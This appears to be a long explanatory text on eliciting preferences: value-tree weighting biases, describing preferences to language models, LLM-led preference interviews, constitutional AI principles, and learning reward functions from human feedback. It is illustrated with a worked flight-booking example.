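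Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start with equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Suppose the traveller adjusts only halfway. With two attributes, the weights start at 0.50 each and end at 0.55 for price and 0.45 for time. When time is split into two attributes, price starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.47, leaving 0.53 for the two kinds of time. The implied value of an hour rises from about $25 to $34, although the traveller's preferences haven't changed. Jacobi and Hobbs's model estimates how strongly people are drawn to equal weights and corrects for it.

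*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. The proposed explanation is that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly reflect how much more one matters than another. If so, always reducing the weight of split attributes would make some people's weights less accurate. It is safer to ask for weights with the attribute whole and again with it split, then have the person resolve any difference.

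### Where the methods disagree

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked 407 people, mostly students, to compare three jobs using attributes they chose themselves. Each person used direct weighting, SMART, swing weighting, trade-offs and one version of AHP. All five methods favoured the same job for 69% of people, and gave the same full ranking for 56%.

The weights differed more. With direct weighting, swing weighting and trade-offs, the most important attribute had on average 1.2 to 1.6 times the weight of the second most important. With SMART, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.8, and with the standard AHP scale it was almost 4. Some participants used a "balanced" AHP scale, on which "slightly more important" means 1.5 instead of 3. This reduced the ratio to between 2.2 and 2.4, because people chose much the same phrases whatever numbers they stood for.

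The analyst's choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the person's answer. If the traveller says that price is "slightly more important" than time, the balanced scale gives price a weight of 0.60 and makes an hour worth $20, while the standard scale gives price a weight of 0.75 and makes an hour worth $10.

People's habits with numbers also affect the other methods. In swing weighting, 62% of people used only multiples of ten. Someone might give two attributes 100 and 80 points, and three attributes 100, 80 and 50, so the gap between the highest and lowest weights grows with the number of attributes. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that analysts can use whichever method they like, but should use more than one to reveal inconsistencies. I think analysts should also always convert the weights back into a trade-off, such as dollars per hour, and ask whether it seems right.

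Trade-off questions avoid vague words like "important", but people find them difficult. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen collected usable trade-off data from 373 people, who worked online without an interviewer. Of these, 35 gave answers that implied one of their chosen attributes was worth nothing to them. Only 36 were perfectly consistent, and all of them treated every attribute as equally important.

Answers to trade-off questions also depend on which attribute people adjust. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people to compare apartments by rent, commute and distance to shops. In one procedure, people adjusted their most important attribute to match a full improvement in each of the others. In a second, they adjusted each of the remaining attributes to match a full improvement in the least important one.

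| Attribute | Adjusting the most important | Matching the least important | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Middle | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Least important | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start at an attribute's worst level and don't move far enough from it. They recommend combining the two procedures so that the errors partly cancel. This is plausible, but nobody knows the participants' true weights, so we can't tell whether the combination is more accurate than either procedure alone.

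*Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt, 1991) tested four methods by asking 200 people to weight attributes for evaluating possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. The methods were ratio judgements (as in SMART), swing weighting, trade-offs and pricing out.

The researchers first tested internal consistency, meaning whether people's rankings agreed with their numerical answers within the same method. Trade-offs were the least consistent. The researchers then compared the methods with one another. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, while ratio judgements and swing weights agreed most closely.

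The results were different when the researchers tested external validity by comparing participants' weights with those given by managers at the US Department of Energy. Pricing out came closest to the managers' weights, while ratio judgements and swing weights did poorly enough for the researchers to question their usefulness. An analyst who looked only at agreement between methods would therefore have rejected pricing out. But the managers' weights are a debatable benchmark, since participants could have understood every question and cared about different things than the managers did. The researchers recommended using trade-offs together with pricing out, and having an interviewer help people resolve contradictions.

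### Building a complete model

Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic guide to turning such answers into a complete value function. The analyst first lists the attributes that matter to the person, taking care not to count the same benefit twice, and then sets the worst and best level of each.

The next step is to find a curve for each attribute that converts its levels into scores from 0 to 1. A common method starts by finding the level halfway in value between the worst and the best, which scores 0.5. Sun and colleagues' question, adapted to flights, would be: "A fare could fall from $1,000 to some middle price, or from that price to $400. What middle price would make you accept the same increase in journey time for either fall?" The traveller would say $700, while someone who minds high fares more might say $800. Repeating the question for each half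 of the range gives the prices that score 0.25 and 0.75.

The curve also affects weights that come from trade-offs. Suppose this second person agrees that a 40-hour flight for $600 is as good as a 20-hour flight for $1,000. If their curve is straight between $800 and $400, a $600 fare scores 0.75 instead of 0.67, so the weights are 0.57 for price and 0.43 for time. Swing weights don't depend on the curve, because they compare only the worst and best levels.

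### Testing independence

Before adding up the scores, the analyst has to check whether the attributes interact. Suppose the flights also differ in their seats, and a traveller says that a 20-hour flight for $1,000 is as good as a 40-hour flight for $600 when both have cramped seats. The analyst then asks whether the flights would still be equally good if both had flat beds. The traveller described earlier, who would pay $20 to avoid an hour in a cramped seat but only $5 to avoid an hour in a flat bed, would now prefer the $600 flight. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of check for apartments.

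Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, warn that failing to find independent attributes can be a serious trap. Sometimes the analyst can fix the problem by redefining them. If hours in a cramped seat and hours in a flat bed become separate attributes, that traveller can simply choose the flight with the lowest total of

price + 20 × hours in a cramped seat + 5 × hours in a flat bed

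This test concerns only which trade-offs a person would accept. If the model must also measure strength of preference, an additive formula works only if an improvement in one attribute is worth the same amount whatever the levels of the others. John and von Winterfeldt (1982), in *Learning and Recovering Additive and Multiplicative Value Functions*, give the example of diamonds. If better quality adds more value to a large diamond than to a small one, an additive formula doesn't fit. A multiplicative formula can still work if size changes how much each improvement in quality is worth but not which improvements are worth more than others.

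### When the whole is worth more than the sum

Let v₁ and v₂ be a diamond's scores for size and quality, and let w₁ and w₂ be their weights. The multiplicative value function is

1 + Wv = (1 + Ww₁v₁)(1 + Ww₂v₂)

where W measures how the attributes interact. Multiplying out the brackets and dividing by W gives

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + Ww₁w₂v₁v₂

If W is positive, the attributes are complements, so each is worth more when the other is good. If W is negative, they are substitutes. If W is zero, the last term disappears and the function is additive. The best diamond has a score of 1 on both attributes and a total value of 1, so

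W = (1 − w₁ − w₂) / (w₁w₂)

Suppose the best diamond is worth $10,000 and the worst is worth almost nothing. Someone values a large diamond of the worst quality at $4,000, and a tiny diamond of the best quality also at $4,000. Both weights are then 0.4, and W is 0.2/0.16 = 1.25. A diamond halfway up both scales has a value of

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45

which is $4,500. An additive model with equal weights would put it at $5,000. If the person had instead valued each of the first two diamonds at $7,000, W would be −0.82 and the middling diamond would be worth $6,000.

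The weights in this model don't have to sum to 1. In the first case, the missing 0.2 is the extra value of having both size and quality. Asking people to divide 100 points would never reveal this extra value, because it forces the weights to sum to 100. Instead, the analyst has to ask how much of the best diamond's value each improvement would provide by itself. With three attributes, finding W means solving a quadratic equation, and with four or more, a computer has to search for it.

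Models for risky choices need different tests, which use gambles. One test asks the person to choose between two 50-50 gambles. The first gives either the best diamond or the worst, and the second gives either the large, poor diamond or the tiny, excellent one. If utility is additive, the person should find the gambles equally good. With both weights at 0.4 and a positive W, the first gamble has an average utility of 0.5 and the second has 0.4, so the person should prefer the first.

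A multiplicative utility function requires a weaker condition. To check it, the analyst asks what guaranteed quality would be as good as a 50-50 gamble between the worst and best quality, first for tiny diamonds and then for large ones. The two answers should match, and so should the answers to the corresponding questions about size.

John and von Winterfeldt taught 20 students rules for pricing diamonds and then gave them the first test. None of the students found the gambles equally good, including the eight who had learned an additive rule. Attitudes to risk could explain this, since the first gamble can leave someone with the worst diamond. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a model of riskless choices needs an interaction term.

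### Checking the model against new choices

Once the form is settled, the analyst sets the weights, preferably with two methods, and discusses any difference between the results with the person. Finally, the analyst tests the model on choices that were not used to build it. The traveller's model gives a 28-hour flight for $600 a value of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for flight A. If the traveller still prefers flight A, the analyst should find out why. The weight on time may be too low, or the 28-hour flight may land at three in the morning, in which case the model needs an attribute for arrival time. The traveller may also decide, after seeing the calculation, that their first reaction was a mistake.

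## Describing preferences in words to an AI system

A decision analyst turns a person's answers into a formula and checks it against new choices. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can choose without a formula. It can read a paragraph about what the traveller likes and pick a flight from a list. The paragraph and the model together then act as the value function.

A written description of preferences can be a user's instruction to an AI system (a prompt), a developer's list of principles for judging the system's outputs, or the transcript of an interview in which a language model asks the questions. Unlike a formula, which gives the same answer on every computer, the same description can lead two language models to make different choices.

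### What "buy the cheapest flight" leaves out

An assistant that follows this instruction literally will buy flight B ($550, 35 hours) rather than flight A ($700, 25 hours), although the traveller prefers A by $50. It would also choose a 40-hour flight for $549 over flight B, adding five hours to save one dollar. In effect, the instruction sets the value of an hour at zero. It also omits dates, baggage, refunds and whether the traveller would accept a night in an airport. The traveller probably meant "the cheapest reasonable flight", and a human travel agent would guess what "reasonable" means.

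Language models also have to guess. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied these guesses by treating language models as respondents in a choice experiment. They gave the models travel dilemmas, fitted logit models to the answers and calculated the implied willingness to pay.

A user could check an instruction by working out what trade-off the assistant's choice implies. Suppose an assistant told to find "a cheap flight that isn't too long" picks a 22-hour flight for $900 over a 30-hour flight for $700. The assistant is spending $200 to save 8 hours, which makes sense only if an hour is worth at least $25. If the traveller would pay only $20, they could change the instruction to "add $20 to the fare for each hour of travel and pick the lowest total".

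### Written principles

The AI company Anthropic uses written principles in place of some human judgements. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the company's researchers trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. In the first stage, the model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles, and the researchers train it on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These picks replace human choices in reinforcement learning, so the model can apply a one-sentence principle to thousands of comparisons.

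People can read the principles and argue about them, an advantage that *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) emphasises. Developers can also change the objective by editing the principles, whereas a system trained on human labels would need new labels.

A list of principles, like a request for a "cheap, fast flight", describes what matters but not how to trade one thing off against another. If one principle favours helpful answers and another favours harmless ones, the model applying them has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a little less risk. The list also reflects its writers' preferences, which may differ from those of the people who use the system.

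*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value. A general principle applies to cases its writers never imagined, where a specific one would give no guidance because they fall outside its subject, but it is harder to check and leaves more to the model's interpretation.

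### How well people describe their own preferences

Ellis and Huang (2026) compared written instructions with past choices. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent, Claude Opus 4.5, then predicted each person's later lottery choices. Participants knew the AI would affect their payment, so they had a reason to write carefully.

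| What the AI agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The instructions therefore gave two thirds as much improvement as the choices. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, statistically indistinguishable from the AI's 74%.

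Even two choices could match the instructions, but they had to be the right ones. Two easy choices raised accuracy from 65% to only 68%. Two hard choices were enough to match the instructions, and so were two from a set designed to reveal a well-known inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. If u is their utility function, with u(0) = 0, the first choice implies

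u(30) > 0.8 × u(40)

Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40), which contradicts the second choice, so no utility function fits both choices. People often choose this way, and few would think to mention it in an instruction.

The 73% in the table suggests that words can carry most of the information and that the problem is how people write. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, or about two sentences, while the AI's averaged 1,546. When a participant's instructions were closer in meaning to the AI's, the two sets led to more similar predictions, but similarity in meaning explained only about 2% of the variation.

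The choices gave better predictions for 46% of people, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The two did not differ significantly among people who showed none of the inconsistencies that Ellis and Huang looked for. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of predictions from the instructions and 2.6 points in the accuracy of predictions from the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that the preferences of people with more inconsistencies have more dimensions and are harder to put into words.

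Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Among those whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not distinguishable from chance. Participants who picked the agent given their written instructions believed it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate.

The main results were similar with a second AI model, GPT-5.4, with two exceptions. First, instructions that GPT-5.4 wrote from the choices scored only 71%. It scored 74% when it read Claude's instructions, so its weakness was in writing them. Second, when a person's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49%. A traveller who adds a sentence to a record of past purchases may therefore get quite different results from different assistants.

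This experiment doesn't show that choices generally communicate preferences better than words. The overall difference was three percentage points, or about one choice in 33. Lotteries differ only in amounts of money and their probabilities, and the AI predicted the same kinds of choices it had seen, which favours past choices over general descriptions. Ellis and Huang also had to treat people's later choices as their true preferences. Someone might write "always take the highest average payoff" and then nervously choose a safer lottery. An agent that followed the instruction would be scored as wrong, even if the person would have preferred it to do so.

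### Broad priorities and concrete requests

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and creativity, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. People who prioritised an attribute tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it.

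Concrete requests were a better guide to preferences about concrete features. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for brevity gave less credit for length in their ratings, even if they had made the request in a previous conversation. People who had asked for longer answers gave more credit for length. By the same logic, "no layovers over three hours" should help an assistant more than "comfort is important to me". Developers can also systematically collect comments on particular features and train a reward model on them.

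Knowing about the individual still improved predictions very little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the largest gain from personal information was 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer gained 1.11. They also describe PRISM-X, a study that recruited 530 of the same people two years later and found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own data. People did have different preferences, including stable differences in how much they valued length, for example, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate those differences well.

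### Letting the language model ask

An interview can draw out details that people wouldn't think to write down. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model reads the conversation so far and writes the next question. Afterwards, a language model reads the whole transcript and predicts the person's judgements of new cases.

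They treated the design of an interview as a trade-off, in which the aim is to minimise

α × cost to the person + β × disagreement between the model's judgements and the person's

where α and β set the relative importance of effort and accuracy. They tested three kinds of question.

| Question | Adapted to flights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case to judge | "Would you take a 28-hour flight for $600 that lands at 3 a.m.?" | Covers one case at a time |
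| Yes or no | "Would you ever accept an overnight layover?" | Leaves out degrees and conditions |
| Open | "What makes a long journey bearable for you?" | Can be too broad or hard to answer |

The study involved 388 people, 20 to 30 for each combination of method and subject. They spent up to five minutes describing which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked the questions and then estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each new case. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how much higher this score was than with no interaction.

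GATE scored higher than prompts that people wrote themselves in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written prompts in all three subjects, though the study was too small to confirm this for moral judgements. For articles, GATE also did significantly better than having people label examples. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less.

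For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information. This may have been noise, but some people also contradicted themselves. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking about a ".edu" address could have revealed the mistake before the person finished the instructions.

### What longer interviews add

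In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each, on subjects from their childhoods to their views on current affairs. A language model then used the transcripts to predict the participants' answers to a large social survey.

| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
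|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Two hours of conversation did no better than conventional survey questions, but combining them did better than either alone. Removing a random 80% of each transcript reduced accuracy only to 67.1%, which still left about three quarters of the gain over demographics. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because the remaining 20% came from throughout the two-hour conversation.

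The interviews did not help to predict choices with real money, such as how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 when the researchers predicted the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. This seriously limits how useful interviews are to an assistant that spends its user's money.

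Interviews may also add little when a system already has many judgements from the same person. Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5 and answer 35 interview questions. A system that learned from 255 of each person's ratings had an average error of 0.561 on the remaining 45. Adding features that a language model devised partly from the interviews reduced the error to 0.549. When the language model devised features without the interviews, the error was 0.552.

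Abe and colleagues call the interviews crucial because the system beat the original by a statistically significant margin only when it used them. But the difference between 0.552 and 0.549 is tiny. They also report that the system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than the ratings the same people gave at least two weeks later. A new rating has its own random error, which a steady prediction avoids, so this result doesn't show that the system understood people better than they understood themselves. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, a person's two ratings typically differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from the person's true average.

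### Asking the right number of questions

More questions don't always lead to a better answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests how well AI assistants clarify vague requests, including product searches. It reports that Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest interaction cost but was the worst at identifying what the user wanted. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked less, but was less accurate than the best model, Llama 4 Maverick.

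The best kind of question also changes during a conversation. In a user study with eight scenarios, *When and How to Ask* (2026) compared questions about attributes ("do you need a checked bag?") with questions about particular items ("would this flight suit you?"). Neither kind alone was enough for every stage, from first exploring the options to reconsidering a recommendation.

Many people enjoy being interviewed. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents found an AI interview more motivating than a standard survey, and most said the interview captured their views much better. People who chose to speak were more enthusiastic than those who typed, though part of the difference may come from who chose each format.

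But feeling understood can make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke a requirement in the task.

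Users were especially likely to miss an error close to something the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether a user wants to install a lock personally, respect the answer, and then recommend an installation date after the user's deadline. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has learned their preferences. Listing the requirements next to the recommendation would be safer, because the user could then check them.

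### Rare cases, reasons and exceptions

Words have a clear advantage over past choices when those choices include no relevant example. A traveller can write "never route me through a country where I need a visa" before seeing such a flight. A purchase history with no such flights doesn't show whether the traveller avoided them or never came across one.

Reasons also show how far a preference extends. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who likes articles about tennis might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and their reading history could be the same either way. A traveller who pays $900 to reach a funeral on time can explain that an hour isn't usually worth so much to them.

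Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, used people's explanations of their preferences to set the behaviour of a household robot. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of the robot helping to prepare a meal and commented in their own words. A language model turned their comments into rules with default settings, exceptions and reasons. One rule kept the robot at a medium distance by default but farther away when it approached the user's side, because the user had found that uncomfortable.

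Giving this feedback took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average, compared with 4 minutes and 10 seconds for a questionnaire, but participants found it less mentally demanding. When they compared pairs of settings instead, they completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit. This version of the method was demanding because it covered every pair rather than only the most informative ones. Participants and occupational therapists approved of the rules that came from the comments, but Shankar and colleagues did not test whether they were more accurate than rules from the other two methods. People can also explain each judgement aloud, though this takes longer.

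A single statement can also settle many comparisons. "Never land after midnight, and otherwise count an hour as $20" is enough to rank ten flights, which form 45 pairs. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin et al., 2025) uses a language model to turn such statements into pairwise choices, then fits a statistical model with uncertainty estimates. In tests on problems such as car design, this method found better options than methods that learned from conventional feedback, especially when feedback was scarce. However, the tests used invented value functions, so they don't show how well the method handles the vague or mistaken statements real people make.

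Assistants can also combine words with choices. *GUIDE* (2026) describes an interview system that uses pairwise choices, stated rules and free text to update a single set of weights. If the conversation reveals a new attribute, the system can add it without diluting the weights it has already learned. For example, if a traveller first mentions visas halfway through an interview, the system would keep its estimate that they value an hour at $20.

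## Learning a reward function from human feedback

A language model that reads a description of someone's preferences has to interpret it again for every decision. Developers can instead train the language model to produce outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of the language model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements. The reward model can then score far more outputs than people could read, and the language model learns to produce outputs that score highly.

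### From one comparison to a trained system

Suppose a company wants to train a travel assistant.

1. The assistant writes two replies to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better reply.
3. The company fits a reward model to many such choices. This is usually a neural network that takes a request and a reply and returns a number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores.

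As in a choice experiment, fitting means making the observed choices as probable as possible. Developers do this by minimising a loss. For one comparison between replies A and B,

loss = −m × ln P(A over B) − (1 − m) × ln P(B over A)

where m is 1 if the person prefers A, 0 if they prefer B and 0.5 if they call it a tie. The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards in place of values, and the total loss is the sum over all comparisons.

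Suppose reply A recommends flight A, reply B recommends flight B, and a barely trained reward model scores the replies 0.2 and 0.7. The predicted chance that the traveller prefers reply A is 1/(1 + exp(0.5)), or 38%. If the traveller picks A, the loss is −ln 0.38 = 0.97. A model that gave A a 90% chance would have a loss of 0.11.

The loss falls fastest when A's score rises and B's score falls by equal amounts. If each score moves by 0.31, half of the 0.62 probability that the model wrongly gave to B, A's score becomes 0.51 and B's becomes 0.39. The predicted chance of A rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. A real algorithm changes the network's parameters rather than the two scores directly, so the scores of similar replies move too. A few thousand comparisons can therefore be enough to score millions of replies, but a careless answer can also affect the scores of replies that the person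 never saw.

### Where the procedure came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this procedure work with modern neural networks, after others had tried the basic approach on simpler problems. Participants watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an AI agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot, and chose the better clip in each pair. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that task by hand.

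The reward model also included a 10% chance that a person responds at random, to account for careless answers. The ordinary formula implies that people almost never make a mistake when one clip is much better. If the formula gives a 0.2% chance to the clip a person mistakenly chose, that one mistake adds 6.2 to the loss. Including random responses raises the chance to 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.05, or about 5%, and the mistake adds only 3.0.

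Language models have since become the main use of RLHF. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) observes that pairwise comparisons are now so common that some people use "RLHF" to mean learning from them. For language models, people usually compare complete replies, whereas Christiano and colleagues' participants compared fragments of a longer task. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the system directly to fit the comparisons. In others, such as Anthropic's constitutional method, an AI system makes some of the comparisons.

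### Treating every signal as a choice

People can teach an AI system in many ways other than comparing outputs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formula for interpreting them. It treats any piece of feedback as a choice from the set of signals that the person could have given:

P(signal) = exp(β × R(signal)) / sum of exp(β × R) over every possible signal

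R is the reward of the behaviour that a signal stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best signal. To use the formula, a researcher has to specify the possible signals and the behaviour each one stands for.

| Feedback | Possible signals | What the signal stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "A" or "B" | The flight the traveller names |
| Demonstration | Every booking the traveller could make | The booking they make |
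| Correction | Every change they could make to the assistant's booking | The booking after the change |
| Rating | Approve or disapprove | Approve: the assistant's booking. Disapprove: the booking they expected |
| Statement about features | Every instruction they could give | A random pick from the bookings that fit the instruction |

The entry for ratings reflects evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A traveller who expected a $600 fare might give a reasonable $650 flight a low rating, and an assistant that treated that rating as an absolute score would learn to avoid a good flight.

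For statements, the formula accounts for what the person could have said but didn't. For example, "No overnight layovers" is consistent with booking no flight at all, but a traveller who wanted to stay at home would have said so. Inverse reinforcement learning, described earlier, is the case where every signal is a demonstration.

Because every signal goes through the same formula, an assistant can combine them. Suppose it starts out thinking that an hour is equally likely to be worth $10 or $20 to a traveller, and that each dollar counts for 0.02 on the model's scale. The traveller then chooses flight A ($700, 25 hours) over flight B ($550, 35 hours). This choice has a 73% chance if an hour is worth $20 and a 27% chance if it is worth $10, so the probability of $20 rises from 50% to 73%. Later the assistant books flight B, and the traveller changes the booking to a 28-hour flight for $600.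 If the correction is a choice between those two flights, it has an 86% chance at $20 an hour and a 60% chance at $10. The probability of $20 becomes

(0.73 × 0.86) / (0.73 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.60) = 80%

The calculation assumes that errors in the two signals are independent. Like inferences from purchases, it also depends on knowing which other flights the traveller could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues warn that an AI system with a wrong model of the person could learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

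They also tested which kind of feedback a system should request next. In their simulated environments, demonstrations were most informative when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine-tuning.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of different feedback types. A computer program, rather than people, generated all the feedback from reward functions that the researchers already knew. The ten environments were a robot arm, three driving tasks, and six simulated bodies that learn to run, hop or swim. For each type of feedback, the program produced data sets of 10,000 items.

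| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a 50-step stretch of behaviour from 1 to 10 by its true reward |
| Comparison | Picked whichever of two stretches had the higher true reward, leaving out close pairs |
| Demonstration | Recorded a trained expert agent |
| Correction | Replaced a stretch of behaviour with a better one by the expert |
| Description | Gave the average true reward of a group of similar situations and actions |
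| Descriptive preference | Picked the group with the higher average reward |

When the feedback contained no errors, both kinds of description generally produced the best-performing agents, with exceptions such as the simulated swimmer, where demonstrations did best. Comparisons had no general advantage, despite their popularity. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents that matched the expert, but in others, including the swimmer, every type produced agents that performed much worse than those trained on the true reward function.

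Metz and colleagues then added errors to the feedback and, for two of the running and walking bodies, measured how closely the learned rewards tracked the true ones. Rewards learned from descriptions held up best, while those learned from ratings and comparisons deteriorated more. Rewards learned from demonstrations were less affected, but they had tracked the true rewards poorly even without the errors. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes improved the final agent, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between similar stretches of behaviour.

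These results don't help much in choosing which kind of feedback to request from people. The program's descriptions were averages of the true reward, and a person can't look at a group of situations and report such a number. Providing 10,000 demonstrations is also harder than providing 10,000 ratings. Finally, the simulated errors were random, whereas anchoring and attribute-splitting effects distort people's answers in consistent directions.

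A reward model that tracked the true reward closely did not reliably produce a good agent, a finding that may matter more for RLHF in general. For a simulated four-legged body called Ant, the learned rewards correlated well with the true ones, but the agents performed poorly. For a simulated humanoid, the correlations were lower, yet the agents came close to expert performance. Developers therefore can't judge a reward model only by its accuracy on behaviour they have already collected. Averaging the reward models from all six feedback types didn't solve the problem. The average matched the best single type for one running body, but did no better than a typical single type for a walking one.

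### What comparisons can reveal that demonstrations can't

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) proves that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

| Flight | Price | Hours | Total cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $700 | 25 | $1,200 |
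| B | $550 | 35 | $1,250 |
| C | $700 | 30 | $1,300 |
| D | $900 | 22 | $1,340 |

A traveller demonstrates their preferences by booking flight A. Rejecting B means that an hour is worth at least $15 to them, and rejecting D means that it is worth at most $67. Rejecting C reveals nothing new, because C costs the same as A and takes longer. Repeating the demonstration never narrows this range.

Comparisons can also cover flights the traveller would never book. Preferring B to C means an hour is worth at most $30, and preferring C to D lowers that limit to $25. All the comparisons together put the value of an hour between $15 and $25.

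The general proof follows the same reasoning. A demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons between the best option and its alternatives. A complete set of comparisons includes these and also ranks the inferior options. It also includes the comparisons implied by corrections, which are only between behaviours that start from the same situation, and by emergency stops, which are only between a course of action and the same course cut short.

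The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the system already knows, and that the teacher never makes a mistake, can compare any two courses of action, and has unlimited time. It also assumes that at least one comparison adds something the other feedback doesn't already imply. Given these assumptions, the result is nearly true by definition, because the allowed comparisons include everything the other methods can express.

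When feedback is limited, the order can reverse. One demonstration in the flight example sets a lower and an upper limit on the value of an hour, whereas comparing A with B sets only the lower one. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed down the reward function more than five of any other signal. Comparisons took 15 to 20 questions to become about as informative. This agrees with Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are most useful early on.

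The choice of questions also matters. In a game with pools of lava, comparisons between randomly chosen routes taught the system less than emergency stops did. Lava was by far the most important thing to avoid, and people would mostly hit the stop button just before the agent entered it. Two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

Even unlimited comparisons can leave the reward uncertain if the environment is too uniform. If every flight took 25 hours, no number of choices would reveal the value of an hour. The assistant could perform perfectly until it had to handle a route with flights of different lengths. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result and recommend selecting varied environments before selecting questions.

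### Asking which features mattered

A comparison shows which option someone prefers but not why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked for the reasons too. In their main task, people chose between imaginary mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, shape and smell. They could also say which mushroom was better on each feature, and describe in words which features had mattered.

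The method assumes that any feature a person leaves out of the description didn't affect the choice. It then swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the same answer. If the person leaves out three features, there are seven ways to swap one or more of them, so a single human judgement can yield seven extra comparisons.

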